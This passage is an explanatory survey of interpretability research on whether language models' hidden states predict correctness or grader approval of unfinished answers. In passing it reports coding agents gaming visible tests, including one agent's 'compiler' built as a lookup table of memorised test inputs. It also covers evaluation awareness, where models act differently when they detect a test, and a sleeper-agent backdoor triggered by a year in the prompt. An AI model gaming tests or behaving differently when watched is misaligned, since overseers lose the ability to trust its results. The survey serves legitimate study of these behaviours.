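# Do language models internally predict how their own unfinished answers will be judged?

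## What it would mean for a model to predict how its answer will be judged

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Halfway through an answer, it has computed many internal numbers that don't appear in the text. Researchers have begun to ask whether those numbers contain a prediction of how the answer will end, and in particular how it will be judged. The question draws on interpretability, which studies what goes on inside neural networks, and reinforcement learning, which studies systems that learn from scores.

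### Tokens, hidden states and probes

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step, it takes in the prompt and everything it has written so far (together, the partial answer), gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, samples one from those probabilities and adds it to the end. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a chain of decisions. The state is the partial answer, and the action is the next token. The new state is just the old text with that token added, so the only randomness is in the choice of token.

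A language model turns text into probabilities through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers, often thousands of them, for each token position, called the hidden state. Each layer computes something from the hidden state and adds the result back to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a late hidden state is therefore the sum of everything the earlier layers added. Much of that sum helps predict the next token, but some of it may relate to things much further ahead.

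A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a language model's hidden states. They collect hidden states *h* from many partial answers and label each one, for example 1 if the finished answer was right and 0 if it was not. They then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is high for states labeled 1 and low for states labeled 0. Training the probe does not change the language model. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the method to work from 2015 that read grammatical properties from representations of single words.

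Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, ten right answers and ten wrong ones make a hundred pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If the probe scores the right answer higher in 80 of those pairs, its AUROC is 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Plain accuracy would be a worse measure, because if the model gets 90% of questions right, a useless probe that always predicts "right" is 90% accurate. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can rank answers very well even if its scores are far too high or too low to read as probabilities.

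Steering instead changes the hidden state *h*. The experimenter picks a direction *v*, often the average hidden state in one group of cases minus the average in another, and replaces *h* with *h + αv* while the model runs, where *α* sets the strength. To suppress a direction, the experimenter subtracts the part of *h* that lies along it. The experimenter then checks whether the output changes.

### Value and prediction error

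Suppose a finished answer gets a score *r*, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The value of a partial answer *s* is the score one should expect from there:

V(s) = E[r | s]

One can estimate the value of an unfinished answer by stopping the model partway, having it finish the answer ten separate times, and counting how many continuations end correctly. If 7 of the 10 do, the value is about 0.7. If the model then writes one more paragraph and only 3 of 10 new continuations succeed, the value has dropped to about 0.3. The paragraph then has a prediction error of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which reinforcement learning calls the temporal-difference error. With only ten runs, each estimate has a standard error of roughly 0.14, so a drop of 0.4 is about two standard errors of the difference. That is enough to suspect that the paragraph contains a mistake, but not quite enough to establish it.

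Nikulkov (2026) points out in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* that the value of an unfinished answer is an expectation over tokens not yet written, so it depends on the model that will write them as well as on the text so far. The paper also notes that value captures the expected outcome rather than the intrinsic quality of the existing text. A muddled derivation that the model nearly always repairs therefore has a higher value than the opening of an elegant proof that the model cannot finish.

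The definition implies that the starting value plus all the prediction errors equals the final score. If an answer's value falls from 0.7 to 0.3 and the answer still turns out right (a score of 1), its later prediction errors must add up to 0.7. The definition also implies that exact prediction errors average to zero over the model's own possible next steps, so a partial answer worth 0.7 leads, on average, to partial answers worth 0.7. Errors that consistently lean one way therefore mean the forecast is inaccurate.

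Nikulkov trained a reward model, a separate network that scores other models' answers, to predict its final score at every token of a response. In one example, the prompt asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and the response had 10 where 8 belonged. The predicted score fell sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovered as the later numbers came out right. The recovery makes sense because the score was a graded measure of preference. For a marker who accepts only a perfect list, the prediction should have dropped to zero and stayed there, so the shape of the curve depends on who is marking.

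### Four things a signal might predict

The letter *r* does not specify who is judging the answer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses "grader" for the automated process that scores a model's outputs, and a grader can be wrong. A signal in the hidden states that goes up for "good" answers may be any of the following.

| What the signal predicts | Where the label comes from |
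|---|---|
| The answer is correct | A reference answer, or a check thorough enough to stand in for one |
| The model will call it correct | The model's own verdict when somebody asks |
| The task is going well | Progress along the way, such as an obstacle cleared or a bug found |
| A particular judge will approve | That judge's score, whether or not the judge is right |

The difference between correctness and approval is clearest in code. Suppose a model is writing a database engine and can see a set of tests. One test selects rows, another joins two tables, and a third groups results. The model gets each feature to work alone, and every visible test passes. But the features share no underlying code, so the first real query that joins two tables and groups the result fails. Here, a signal that predicts approval by the visible tests should be close to 1, while one that predicts correctness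 should be close to 0. The model itself might judge the code to be right or wrong. A signal for "going well" would presumably have risen slightly each time another test passed.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has roughly this design. It consists of 30 systems-programming tasks for coding agents, each with visible tests of single features and hidden tests that combine the same features. The hidden tests cover only behaviour the specification already required, and a reference solution passes both sets. Every model evaluated could saturate the visible tests. The worst gap between visible and hidden pass rates was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a lookup table of memorised test inputs.

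Zhao and colleagues read any positive gap as the agent gaming the tests. That seems too strong, since an honest programmer who misunderstands how two features interact would produce the same gap. *Countdown-Code* (2026) does not treat passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones as evidence of cheating by itself, and its monitor checks for values copied from the tests or hard-coded return values. Similarly, a signal in a model's hidden states that predicts "these tests will pass" would be equally high for code with an honest bug and code with hard-coded answers, so it would not indicate intent.

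When the grader is accurate, a signal that predicts its verdict cannot be distinguished from one that tracks whether the answer is correct. Højmark and colleagues make the same point about behaviour: a model that pursues the grader's verdict and a model that pursues the developer's intention act identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wanted. Mathematics problems with one known answer are convenient for this research, but they rarely separate the two signals because the marking is nearly always right. A probe trained on such problems might be detecting either correctness or expected approval, and only cases where the two differ could show which.

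Evaluation awareness is a fifth concept that is easy to confuse with these. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model's recognition that it is being evaluated rather than deployed. It is verbalised when the model's written reasoning contains something like "This appears to be a test", and unverbalised when it shows up only in the hidden states. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) defines the unverbalised kind more strictly, requiring that the internal state not cause the model to write any acknowledgement of the test. Grader awareness is narrower and refers to an internal representation that something will score this output. A model can have either kind of awareness without predicting its score.

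### Readable, informative, used

Evidence about such signals comes in three grades, and a good deal of confusion comes from taking one for another.

At the lowest grade, a probe can read the signal, but Barez and colleagues stress how little follows from this. The probe may be detecting something merely correlated with the property, or, if it is flexible enough, it may have fitted noise. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels means little. Even if the probe does detect the property, this shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) also distinguishes availability from causal use, and *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a case of information that was "present but not used". On trials where a model gave the wrong answer,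 a probe on its last layer identified the right one 74% of the time, about 37 times the rate of chance.

A readable signal can still be good enough for an alarm. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to misbehave when its prompt contained a trigger such as the year 2024. The experimenters compared the model's hidden states after "yes" and after "no" in answer to the question of whether it was doing something dangerous. They used the difference between these states as a direction, which identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99.

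To meet the middle grade, the signal must add information beyond the visible text. If a partial answer already contains "wait, that can't be right", a probe that predicts a poor judgment may add little to what the words already show. The probe therefore needs to be compared with a predictor that uses only the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) ran this kind of comparison on a different property, the capabilities that a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B beat a classifier that only counts words by 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on the aspect, and also beat stronger text-only predictors.

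When hidden states predict the judgment better than a reader of the text does, the significance of that result depends on how capable the reader is. A model with fixed weights computes its hidden states from the partial answer alone, so a reader with unlimited skill and a copy of the model could in principle work out from the text everything the hidden states hold. Saying that hidden states "add to the text" therefore always means that they add to what a particular reader got from it. A result that holds against word counts may disappear against a strong language model given the same text.

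At the highest grade, changing the signal changes behaviour. If pushing the hidden state along a direction reliably makes a model give up sooner or check its work more, that is evidence that the direction affects what the model does. It is weaker evidence about what the direction means, since one push can disturb several things, as Feng and colleagues show. In earlier steering experiments, lowering evaluation awareness also made models refuse fewer harmful requests, which suggests that models behave well because they detect a test. Feng and colleagues instead held 5,000 neurons (single internal units) at their ordinary levels. Across several models and benchmarks, the share of responses that mention a test fell from between 12.6% and 51.8% to at most 1.4%. In one model, QwQ-32B, refusals fell too, even in responses that had never mentioned a test. The mention itself explained only 4–10% of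 the drop in refusals. When the experimenters left the neurons' direct contribution to refusal untouched, about half of the lost refusals came back. A large part of the drop therefore had little to do with whether the model wrote that it was in a test.

The grades are not strictly ordered. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that a representation can affect behaviour without a tested probe being able to read it. Removing a signal may also have no effect because the model holds a second copy elsewhere.

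### Why training might produce such an estimate, and why it need not

In reinforcement learning a model gets its score after it has finished, and training then makes the choices behind good scores more likely. A running estimate of the final score would plainly be useful to a model in that position. There is also a more formal argument. Call the rule by which a model assigns probabilities to next tokens its policy, π. Imagine a policy that is optimal in an idealised "soft" sense: it gets the best trade-off between a high expected score and keeping its choices varied, with a number τ (the temperature) setting how much variety counts. Such a policy obeys

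log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / τ

Here Q(s,a) is the value after adding option *a*, and V(s) is the value before choosing, both in this soft sense. The probabilities of a very good policy therefore incorporate value, and one might guess that a capable model represents something like V internally. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) start their search for value-tracking neurons from this formula, which they offer as motivation rather than proof.

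The caution is right because the policy depends only on the difference Q − V. With τ = 1, if two options have Q values of 2 and 1, their exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so the policy picks them with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. If the Q values are 12 and 11 instead, V rises from 2.31 to 12.31, but both exponentials grow by the same factor, about 22,000, so the probabilities stay the same. A model can therefore choose well between two options without storing whether both are good or both are bad.

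Rafailov and colleagues point out that shifting all of a model's raw token scores in a given state by the same amount leaves the policy unchanged. They also prove that any language model is the soft-optimal policy for *some* reward function. I think this second result weakens the argument more, because even a badly trained model satisfies the formula for a reward nobody wants.

(Correction: the last sentence above should begin "This is the more damaging fact for the argument"; the words before that are a slip.)

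A model's choices don't require it to store an estimate of how its answer will be judged. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, shows that a policy's probabilities, compared with those of the policy that generated its training data, represent differences between action values, and that absolute values need a separate baseline for each state. Zhang's method trains on final scores alone, without a critic, the extra network that many methods use to estimate value. A network trained this way may still develop its own estimate, but the procedure doesn't require one. Højmark and colleagues add that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward.

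The V in the formula also differs from V(s) = E[r | s] because it includes the bonus for variety. *VIMPO* (2026) notes this difference and uses the ordinary expected score in its own training method. With Q values of 2 and 1, the soft value, which includes the bonus, is 2.31, while the plain average over the policy's choices is 1.73. A probe trained on how often answers come out right estimates the expected score without the bonus.

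The level of the value does matter when one option has a fixed payoff. Suppose a model can start over with a 0.5 chance of success. Continuing is better if the current approach has a value of 0.7, but starting over is better if it has a value of 0.3, so a good decision depends on how likely the current approach is to succeed. Training that rewards timely backtracking or admitting doubt creates a stronger incentive to track value than training a model only to write the next line of a proof.

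Nikulkov's reward models show that a model can judge finished responses well but forecast those judgments poorly from unfinished ones. When trained in the standard way, to score only complete responses, the models picked the better of two finished responses 84–94% of the time. Their outputs halfway through the same responses did so only 48–60% of the time, in most cases close to chance. With the added training for consistency across tokens, the largest model reached 88.9% at the halfway point. An output is only one fixed readout of a model's hidden states, so a probe trained to forecast the final judgment might find more information in the standard models' hidden states than their halfway outputs showed.

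## Probes that predict correctness before the answer is written

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked in these models' hidden states for information that predicts whether an answer will be correct.

### Cutting the working into answers

A reasoning model often reaches an answer in its working, then rechecks it and tries again. Suppose a model gets 12, writes "Wait, let me double-check", gets 15, writes "Alternatively", and gets 15 again by another route, giving three intermediate answers. Zhang and colleagues split the working into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained one of seven cues, such as "wait", "alternatively" or "verify". Another language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted the answer from each chunk and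 compared it with the reference answer. The researchers merged chunks with no answer into the nearest chunk that had one. If the right answer is 15, the three chunks are labelled 0, 1 and 1.

Each label describes the answer the model has just reached, not the one it will finally give, so it is not quite the value of the partial answer. In the example, the chunk where the model wrote 12 is labeled 0. But the model ends up right, and it may usually catch slips of this kind, so the value could have been high at that point.

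For each chunk, the probe read the last layer's hidden state *h* at the last token and computed

p = σ(ReLU(hW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂)

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. This is a small neural network with one middle layer. Zhang and colleagues tried middle layers of 32 units, 16 units and none at all, which leaves a plain linear probe, and kept the smallest of the ten versions that did best on held-out training data. In 15 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, that was the linear one. The information therefore doesn't usually need a complicated readout.

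Five of the six models were Llama and Qwen models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its R1 model. The sixth, QwQ-32B, learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The problems came from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems), AIME (a harder competition) and KnowLogic (multiple-choice logic puzzles). For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a thousand MATH problems gave 6,259 training chunks averaging about 600 tokens.

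### How good the predictions were

Stopping a model at "85% sure" requires a good AUROC and also calibration, which means that about 85% of the answers scored near 0.85 are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by score and averages the gap between each group's mean score and the share of its answers that were right. Zhang and colleagues summarise their results as AUROCs above 0.7 and ECEs below 0.1. This summary is broadly fair, although the AUROC on KnowLogic was 0.67 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and some ECEs reached 0.13 or 0.14.

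The table gives the AUROC and then the ECE for R1-Distill-Llama-8B when the probe was trained on one dataset and tested on another. For comparison, a probe trained and tested on AIME had an AUROC of 0.80 and an ECE of 0.10.

| Probe trained on | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
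| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

Probes usually transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, but with QwQ-32B, the MATH probe got an AUROC of only 0.55 on GSM8K. Probes transferred poorly from mathematics to logic. The KnowLogic probe ranked AIME answers as well as the AIME probe did, but its scores were off by 0.31 on average. Right answers were probably much rarer on AIME than in the KnowLogic probe's training data, so the same score corresponded to a different chance of being right on each dataset.

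The Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one number. It is the average squared distance between the forecast *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Forecasting 0.5 every time scores exactly 0.25. Forecasting the overall share of right answers, *b*, every time scores b(1 − b), which is 0.21 if 70% are right and 0.09 if 90% are. A Brier score therefore means little without the model's accuracy. Always forecasting *b* is also perfectly calibrated, even though every answer gets the same forecast, so a low ECE by itself is weak evidence that a probe can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

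For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe's advantage over a constant forecast depends on the test. The published precision and recall imply that about 70% of the model's intermediate answers on the MATH test were right, so a constant forecast would score about 0.21. The probe scored 0.14, a real improvement. On KnowLogic, the probe scored 0.23 against roughly 0.25 for the constant forecast. On AIME, where only about 12% of the answers were right, it scored 0.11 against roughly 0.10, so it did no better than always predicting the average. The AIME test also had just 30 problems. They produced 323 chunks, but chunks from the same problem tend to be right or wrong together.

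Zhang and colleagues also tried Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from the same family that was not trained on long reasoning. Its probe did much worse on MATH. They suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens the signal. This is plausible, but the Instruct model's output counted as a single chunk per problem, so its probe would have had about a sixth as many training examples.

### Reading an answer not yet stated

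Zhang and colleagues first probed the model's hidden state after it reached an intermediate answer. To test whether correctness could be predicted earlier, they took hidden states from the ends of earlier paragraphs in each chunk and labelled each one by whether the next answer was correct. They used R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH for this test.

Accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through the chunk, 69% halfway and 74% at the 95% mark, and it peaked at 79% at the end. Most of the gain came in the first and last tenths, with little change between them. Calibration peaked earlier, with the expected calibration error (ECE) falling sharply after the first paragraph and reaching its lowest point, 0.03, about 60% of the way through.

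The signal is clearly strongest just before the answer, when most of the calculation has been written. Its earlier strength is harder to judge because always predicting "right" would give about 70% accuracy here. An accuracy of 65% or 69% therefore does not by itself show an early signal. The AUROC, which avoids this problem, also rose towards the end of the chunk.

A second problem with calling an answer "not yet stated" is that many chunks begin with the model re-checking an answer it has just given. If that answer was right, the next one probably will be too, so a probe could do well early in the chunk by picking up whether the previous answer was correct. Testing only the first chunk of each problem, before the model has stated any answer, would remove this possibility.

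### Stopping when the probe is confident

Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to cut the model's reasoning short. They checked the probe's score after each intermediate answer. Once the score passed a threshold, they took that answer as final and discarded the rest of the reasoning.

On MATH, R1-Distill-Llama-8B got 88.6% right when it ran to the end. Stopping early with a probe threshold of 0.9 gave the same accuracy with 19% fewer tokens. A threshold of 0.85 gave 88.2% with 24% fewer tokens, a loss of about two problems in a test set of 500. With a threshold of 0.8, the probe method got 87.4%, while stopping after a fixed number of answers got about 82.5% using a similar number of tokens. The probe therefore identified good points to stop, and its savings didn't come only from the working being too long.

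*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* concludes that the models carry information about correctness but do not fully use it. Chen Zhao, a co-author, says in an NYU Shanghai news article of the same title that models "don't use it on their own".

The token saving is real, but it does not firmly establish that the model ignores its own estimate of success. If only the final answer counts, another check carries no penalty and may occasionally correct a wrong answer, so even a model with a perfect estimate would have no reason to stop at 0.85. R1-Distill-Llama-8B was also not rewarded for stopping during training; it learned to imitate R1's reasoning, including the re-checks. Continuing after a right answer is therefore to be expected whether the model ignores its estimate or simply had no incentive to save tokens.

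Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) raise further objections in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*. The stopping experiment allowed at most 10,000 tokens per problem. When they ran R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 2025 AIME, 56.7% of its attempts exceeded that limit, so the result on MATH may not carry over to problems that need long working. They also note that MATH was public before these models were trained. A probe might partly be detecting that the model has memorised an answer, which predicts correctness but has little to do with judging one's own reasoning.

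### Before the first word

Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, tried to predict correctness even earlier, after the model had read the question but before it had written anything. They used two ordinary models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, prompted to think step by step. The models always chose their most probable next token, so each question had exactly one possible answer, and its value was already fixed at 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect) before the model started writing.

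The problems came from AQuA (multiple-choice algebra), Cn-k12 (Chinese school exercises) and a collection of olympiad problems. For each model and dataset, Afzal and colleagues collected 10,000 training and 1,000 test problems, half of which the model got right, so guessing gives 50%. They trained a separate probe, a network with three hidden layers, on every layer of the model. Probes on the model's middle layers generally did best. Human annotators marked Llama's test answers, and GPT-4o mini marked Mistral's. GPT-4o mini agreed with the human annotators on 91% to 95% of Llama's answers.

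As a text-only comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on the output of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, which was given the question and any part of the answer written so far. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and dataset | Probe, nothing written | BERT, nothing written | Probe, answer finished | BERT, answer finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA | 60.0 | 53.5 | 69.4 | 50.6 |
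| Llama, olympiad | 76.4 | 69.1 | 75.9 | 66.9 |
| Llama, Cn-k12 | 69.1 | 66.2 | 70.9 | 62.4 |
| Mistral, AQuA | 64.7 | 60.1 | 80.2 | 71.8 |
| Mistral, olympiad | 71.8 | 68.8 | 75.9 | 69.6 |
| Mistral, Cn-k12 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 71.4 | 68.5 |

The probe beat BERT in every row, but by only 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points before the answer began. With 1,000 test problems, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smallest gaps could be chance. The probe's figures also come from whichever layer did best on the test, which gave it a small advantage. Most of what the probe could predict at this stage was evidently available from the question's wording, so it may have been detecting the question's difficulty.

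On the olympiad problems, Llama's probe did no better after seeing the whole answer than before the first word. On AQuA it improved by nine points overall, but its accuracy first fell to 51.5%, close to guessing, 10% of the way through the answer. Afzal and colleagues compared early and late hidden states and found them more alike on the two datasets where seeing more of the answer added little to the probe's accuracy. The models had a limit of 512 tokens per answer. If graders counted unfinished answers as wrong, the probe could gain accuracy just by predicting which answers would exceed the limit.

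From 60% to 90% of the way through Mistral's answers to AQuA, BERT predicted correctness from the text slightly more accurately than the probe did. When Mistral went wrong, it often wrote that the question or its options seemed to contain a mistake, and BERT may have learned to recognise such remarks. BERT did this even though it is a weak model by current standards and takes in at most 512 tokens at a time, fewer than some of these questions and answers contain together.

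An internal prediction of success does not mean the model already has the answer. Afzal and colleagues interrupted Llama partway through its working on each of 100 problems per dataset and told it to stop all computation and give its answer if it knew it. On the olympiad problems, its reply matched its eventual answer only 28% of the time when it was interrupted halfway, and only 57% of the time with 99% of the working written. These rates may be low partly because Llama handled the unusual instruction poorly. But a person can also correctly expect to solve a problem before having any idea what the solution is.

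### A forecast from asking a question

*What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) tested newer models, mainly from the Qwen3 family. A "student" model worked on a mathematics problem and at certain points wrote a question about one of its steps for a "teacher" model. The probe read the student's hidden states just before and just after the question. It made its prediction before the teacher replied, so any information it used came from the student.

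The probe's target was the fraction of the student's continuations that would be right, estimated from five of them. This is much closer to value than a single right-or-wrong label. The Brier score is calculated the same way, except that *y* is now a fraction such as 0.6. Luo and colleagues report scores falling from 0.157 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 0.121 for the 14-billion-parameter model, which suggests that larger models carry a clearer signal.

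The results in their appendix are less encouraging. The probe scored 0.197 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 0.209 for a 4-billion one and 0.195 for the 14-billion one, so the advantage of size nearly disappears. Its predictions had rank correlations of only 0.24 to 0.33 with the rate of right answers, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Because the outcomes are now fractions, a constant forecast can score well below 0.25. If half the attempts had a success rate of 0.8 and the other half 0.2, always forecasting 0.5 would score 0.09, better than any of the probe's scores. Whether the probe beat a constant forecast therefore depends on how widely the success rates varied.

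Luo and colleagues also used the probe to decide when the student should ask the teacher its question and rewrite the step. When they combined the probe with a separate model that scores reasoning steps, 51.4% of the attempts they selected were ones the student had been getting wrong. Yet asking raised accuracy on the selected attempts by only 0.22 percentage points, because it corrected some wrong answers but made a similar number of right ones wrong. Detecting a likely error evidently did not enable the student to fix it reliably.

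### What a probe cannot show about use

The probes above may have found information that the models never use. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Afzal and colleagues used steering to test this.

Nwadike and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter network, small enough to search thoroughly, from scratch on a number puzzle in which it must combine some of six given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model writes each move and can write BACK to undo one. Every step therefore has an exact label for whether the target is still reachable without going back. Reachability depends only on the puzzle, so a position can be reachable and still have a low value because this model will probably miss the solution.

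Probes that predicted whether the final answer would be right did better than chance early on and reached an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end. The experimenters then steered the model along the probes' directions, along the difference between average hidden states in right and wrong attempts, and along directions optimised to make right answers more likely. None reliably improved accuracy. In one of the better conditions, 5 of 256 answers went from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. Steering did change how long the model wrote and how often it backtracked, but in no consistent way.

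It is too early to conclude that the model doesn't use its estimate. Artificially raising the estimate should not be expected to improve the model's arithmetic. If the model uses the estimate, raising it should make the model backtrack less or stop checking sooner, and lowering it should do the reverse. The inconsistent changes in backtracking are therefore better evidence of whether the model uses the estimate than the lack of improvement in its answers.

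Steering can also succeed for a reason unrelated to the model's judgment of itself. In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) told models to answer mathematics problems briefly, without explanation. They then computed a direction between right and wrong cases in each attention head, a component that moves information between token positions. Most heads encoded the difference between the two. Steering the heads where it was easiest to read lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a MATH test set from 40.8% to 23.6%. When they instead chose heads by their effect on the model's first word, steering raised accuracy on GSM8K by 16 points on average.

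The paper's two worked examples show how. Asked how much milk 30 sheep give if half give 1 kg and half give 2 kg, the unsteered model replied 15 kg. The steered model began with "To find the total milk collected" and worked out the correct answer, 45 kg. Correct answers had more often begun with "To", so steering made the model start calculating. Calculating helps a model answer correctly, but it isn't evidence that the model consulted an estimate of its own success.

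## Whether such probes read the answer's prospects or only the question's difficulty

A probe can predict whether an answer will be right from the question's difficulty alone. Suppose a model gets 95% of problems about prices right but only 20% of problems about counting arrangements, and a test has equal numbers of both. A probe that only detects whether a problem is about counting would reach an AUROC of 0.88, even though it gives every attempt at the same problem the same score. A probe may also pick up hesitant wording that anyone reading the answer could see. In either case, a high AUROC would not show that the model assesses its own work.

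*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) similarly distinguishes awareness of the question from self-awareness. Even a question's format, such as multiple choice, can help predict whether a model will know the answer.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, puts the difficulty objection into a formula. AUROC compares pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If a share λ of those pairs come from the same question, then

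AUROC = λ · AUROC(within questions) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between questions)

A probe that uses only the question gives the same score to every answer to that question, so its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. It can still score right answers above wrong answers to other questions very well, and such cross-question pairs nearly always make up most of the total. For example, with four attempts at each of 100 questions, two right and two wrong every time, only 400 of the 40,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer come from the same question. With one attempt per question, every pair comes from two different questions.

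Difficulty alone can predict correctness well. On 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a measure of each problem's difficulty that ignored the solution predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.873, and many published probes score no higher. Zhang and colleagues also calculated their AUROCs for intermediate answers across different problems, so those results may partly reflect difficulty too.

### Predictions from the question alone

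Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. They used six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. For each model, they averaged the hidden states for questions it got right (μ₁) and for questions it got wrong (μ₀), and took the difference *w* = μ₁ − μ₀ as a direction. A new question's score is how far its hidden state lies along that direction, measured from the midpoint μ of the two averages:

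score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

They found the direction using TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, then tested it on other subjects. For comparison, they trained a classifier on a numerical summary of the question's text produced by a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

| Test questions | Direction in the hidden states | Classifier on the question's text |
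|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.782–0.858 | 0.337–0.528 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.586–0.770 | 0.568–0.638 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.499–0.601 | 0.558–0.598 |

On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the direction for five of the six models, so the hidden states there added little or nothing beyond the wording of the question. The direction transferred much better than the classifier to new factual subjects and to simple sums, which suggests it reflects something about what the model knows, rather than just the style of trivia questions. It failed on GSM8K, where problems take several steps to solve, and training on more trivia questions didn't help.

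These probes read the hidden state at the end of the question, which is the same every time the model answers, so they must give every answer to that question the same score. At best, they can estimate the value of the prompt, which is the model's success rate on that question. Here, as in Afzal and colleagues' experiment, each question had only one possible answer, so predictions about the question could not be distinguished from predictions about the answer.

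The value of the prompt is still worth knowing, and it differs from difficulty for people. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used about 4,000 competition problems with both students' results and models' success rates. Probes on the hidden states before the answer predicted difficulty for students with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. They predicted the model's own success rate less well, at 0.40 to 0.64, but better than a classifier using word counts, at 0.25 to 0.47. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe also predicted the model's failures better than the students' results did.

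The linear probe's forecasts got worse when the model reasoned for longer. Between GPT-OSS-20B's low and high reasoning settings, the model's accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. One would expect this drop if the outcome depends more on what the model generates after the question. But a nonlinear probe still reached 0.76 at the high setting, so some of the information may just have become harder to extract with a linear probe.

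If a model had private information about its chances, its own hidden states should predict them better than another model's would. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size. They trained probes to predict, for example, Llama's correctness from Qwen's hidden states on the same question. Across all questions, the other model's states usually worked about as well as the model's own. But the models were both right or both wrong on 75–80% of questions, so a probe could succeed by detecting whether Qwen would be right. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also tested the probes on only those questions where one model was right and the other wrong. There, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics.

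This is consistent with the finding that probes recover a model's own success rate, because a probe trained on Llama's results can learn from Qwen's hidden states which questions Llama often gets wrong. For mathematics, though, it suggests that most of the information a probe uses before the answer starts is available to any capable model that reads the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similarly small gain from hidden states, which improved the prediction of correctness by at most 3 percentage points over baselines that included the question's broad difficulty category. That improvement was within the noise.

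### The first few tokens of reasoning

Once the model starts writing, different attempts at the same question have different hidden states, so a probe could in principle detect how one attempt is going. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025), a probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 76% after four tokens. David concludes that models track their own progress internally.

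The problems came from MATH, which labels difficulty from 1 to 5. David took 750 easy problems (levels 1 and 2) and 750 hard ones (levels 4 and 5). Qwen3-8B, the main model, answered each problem once and was right on 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones.

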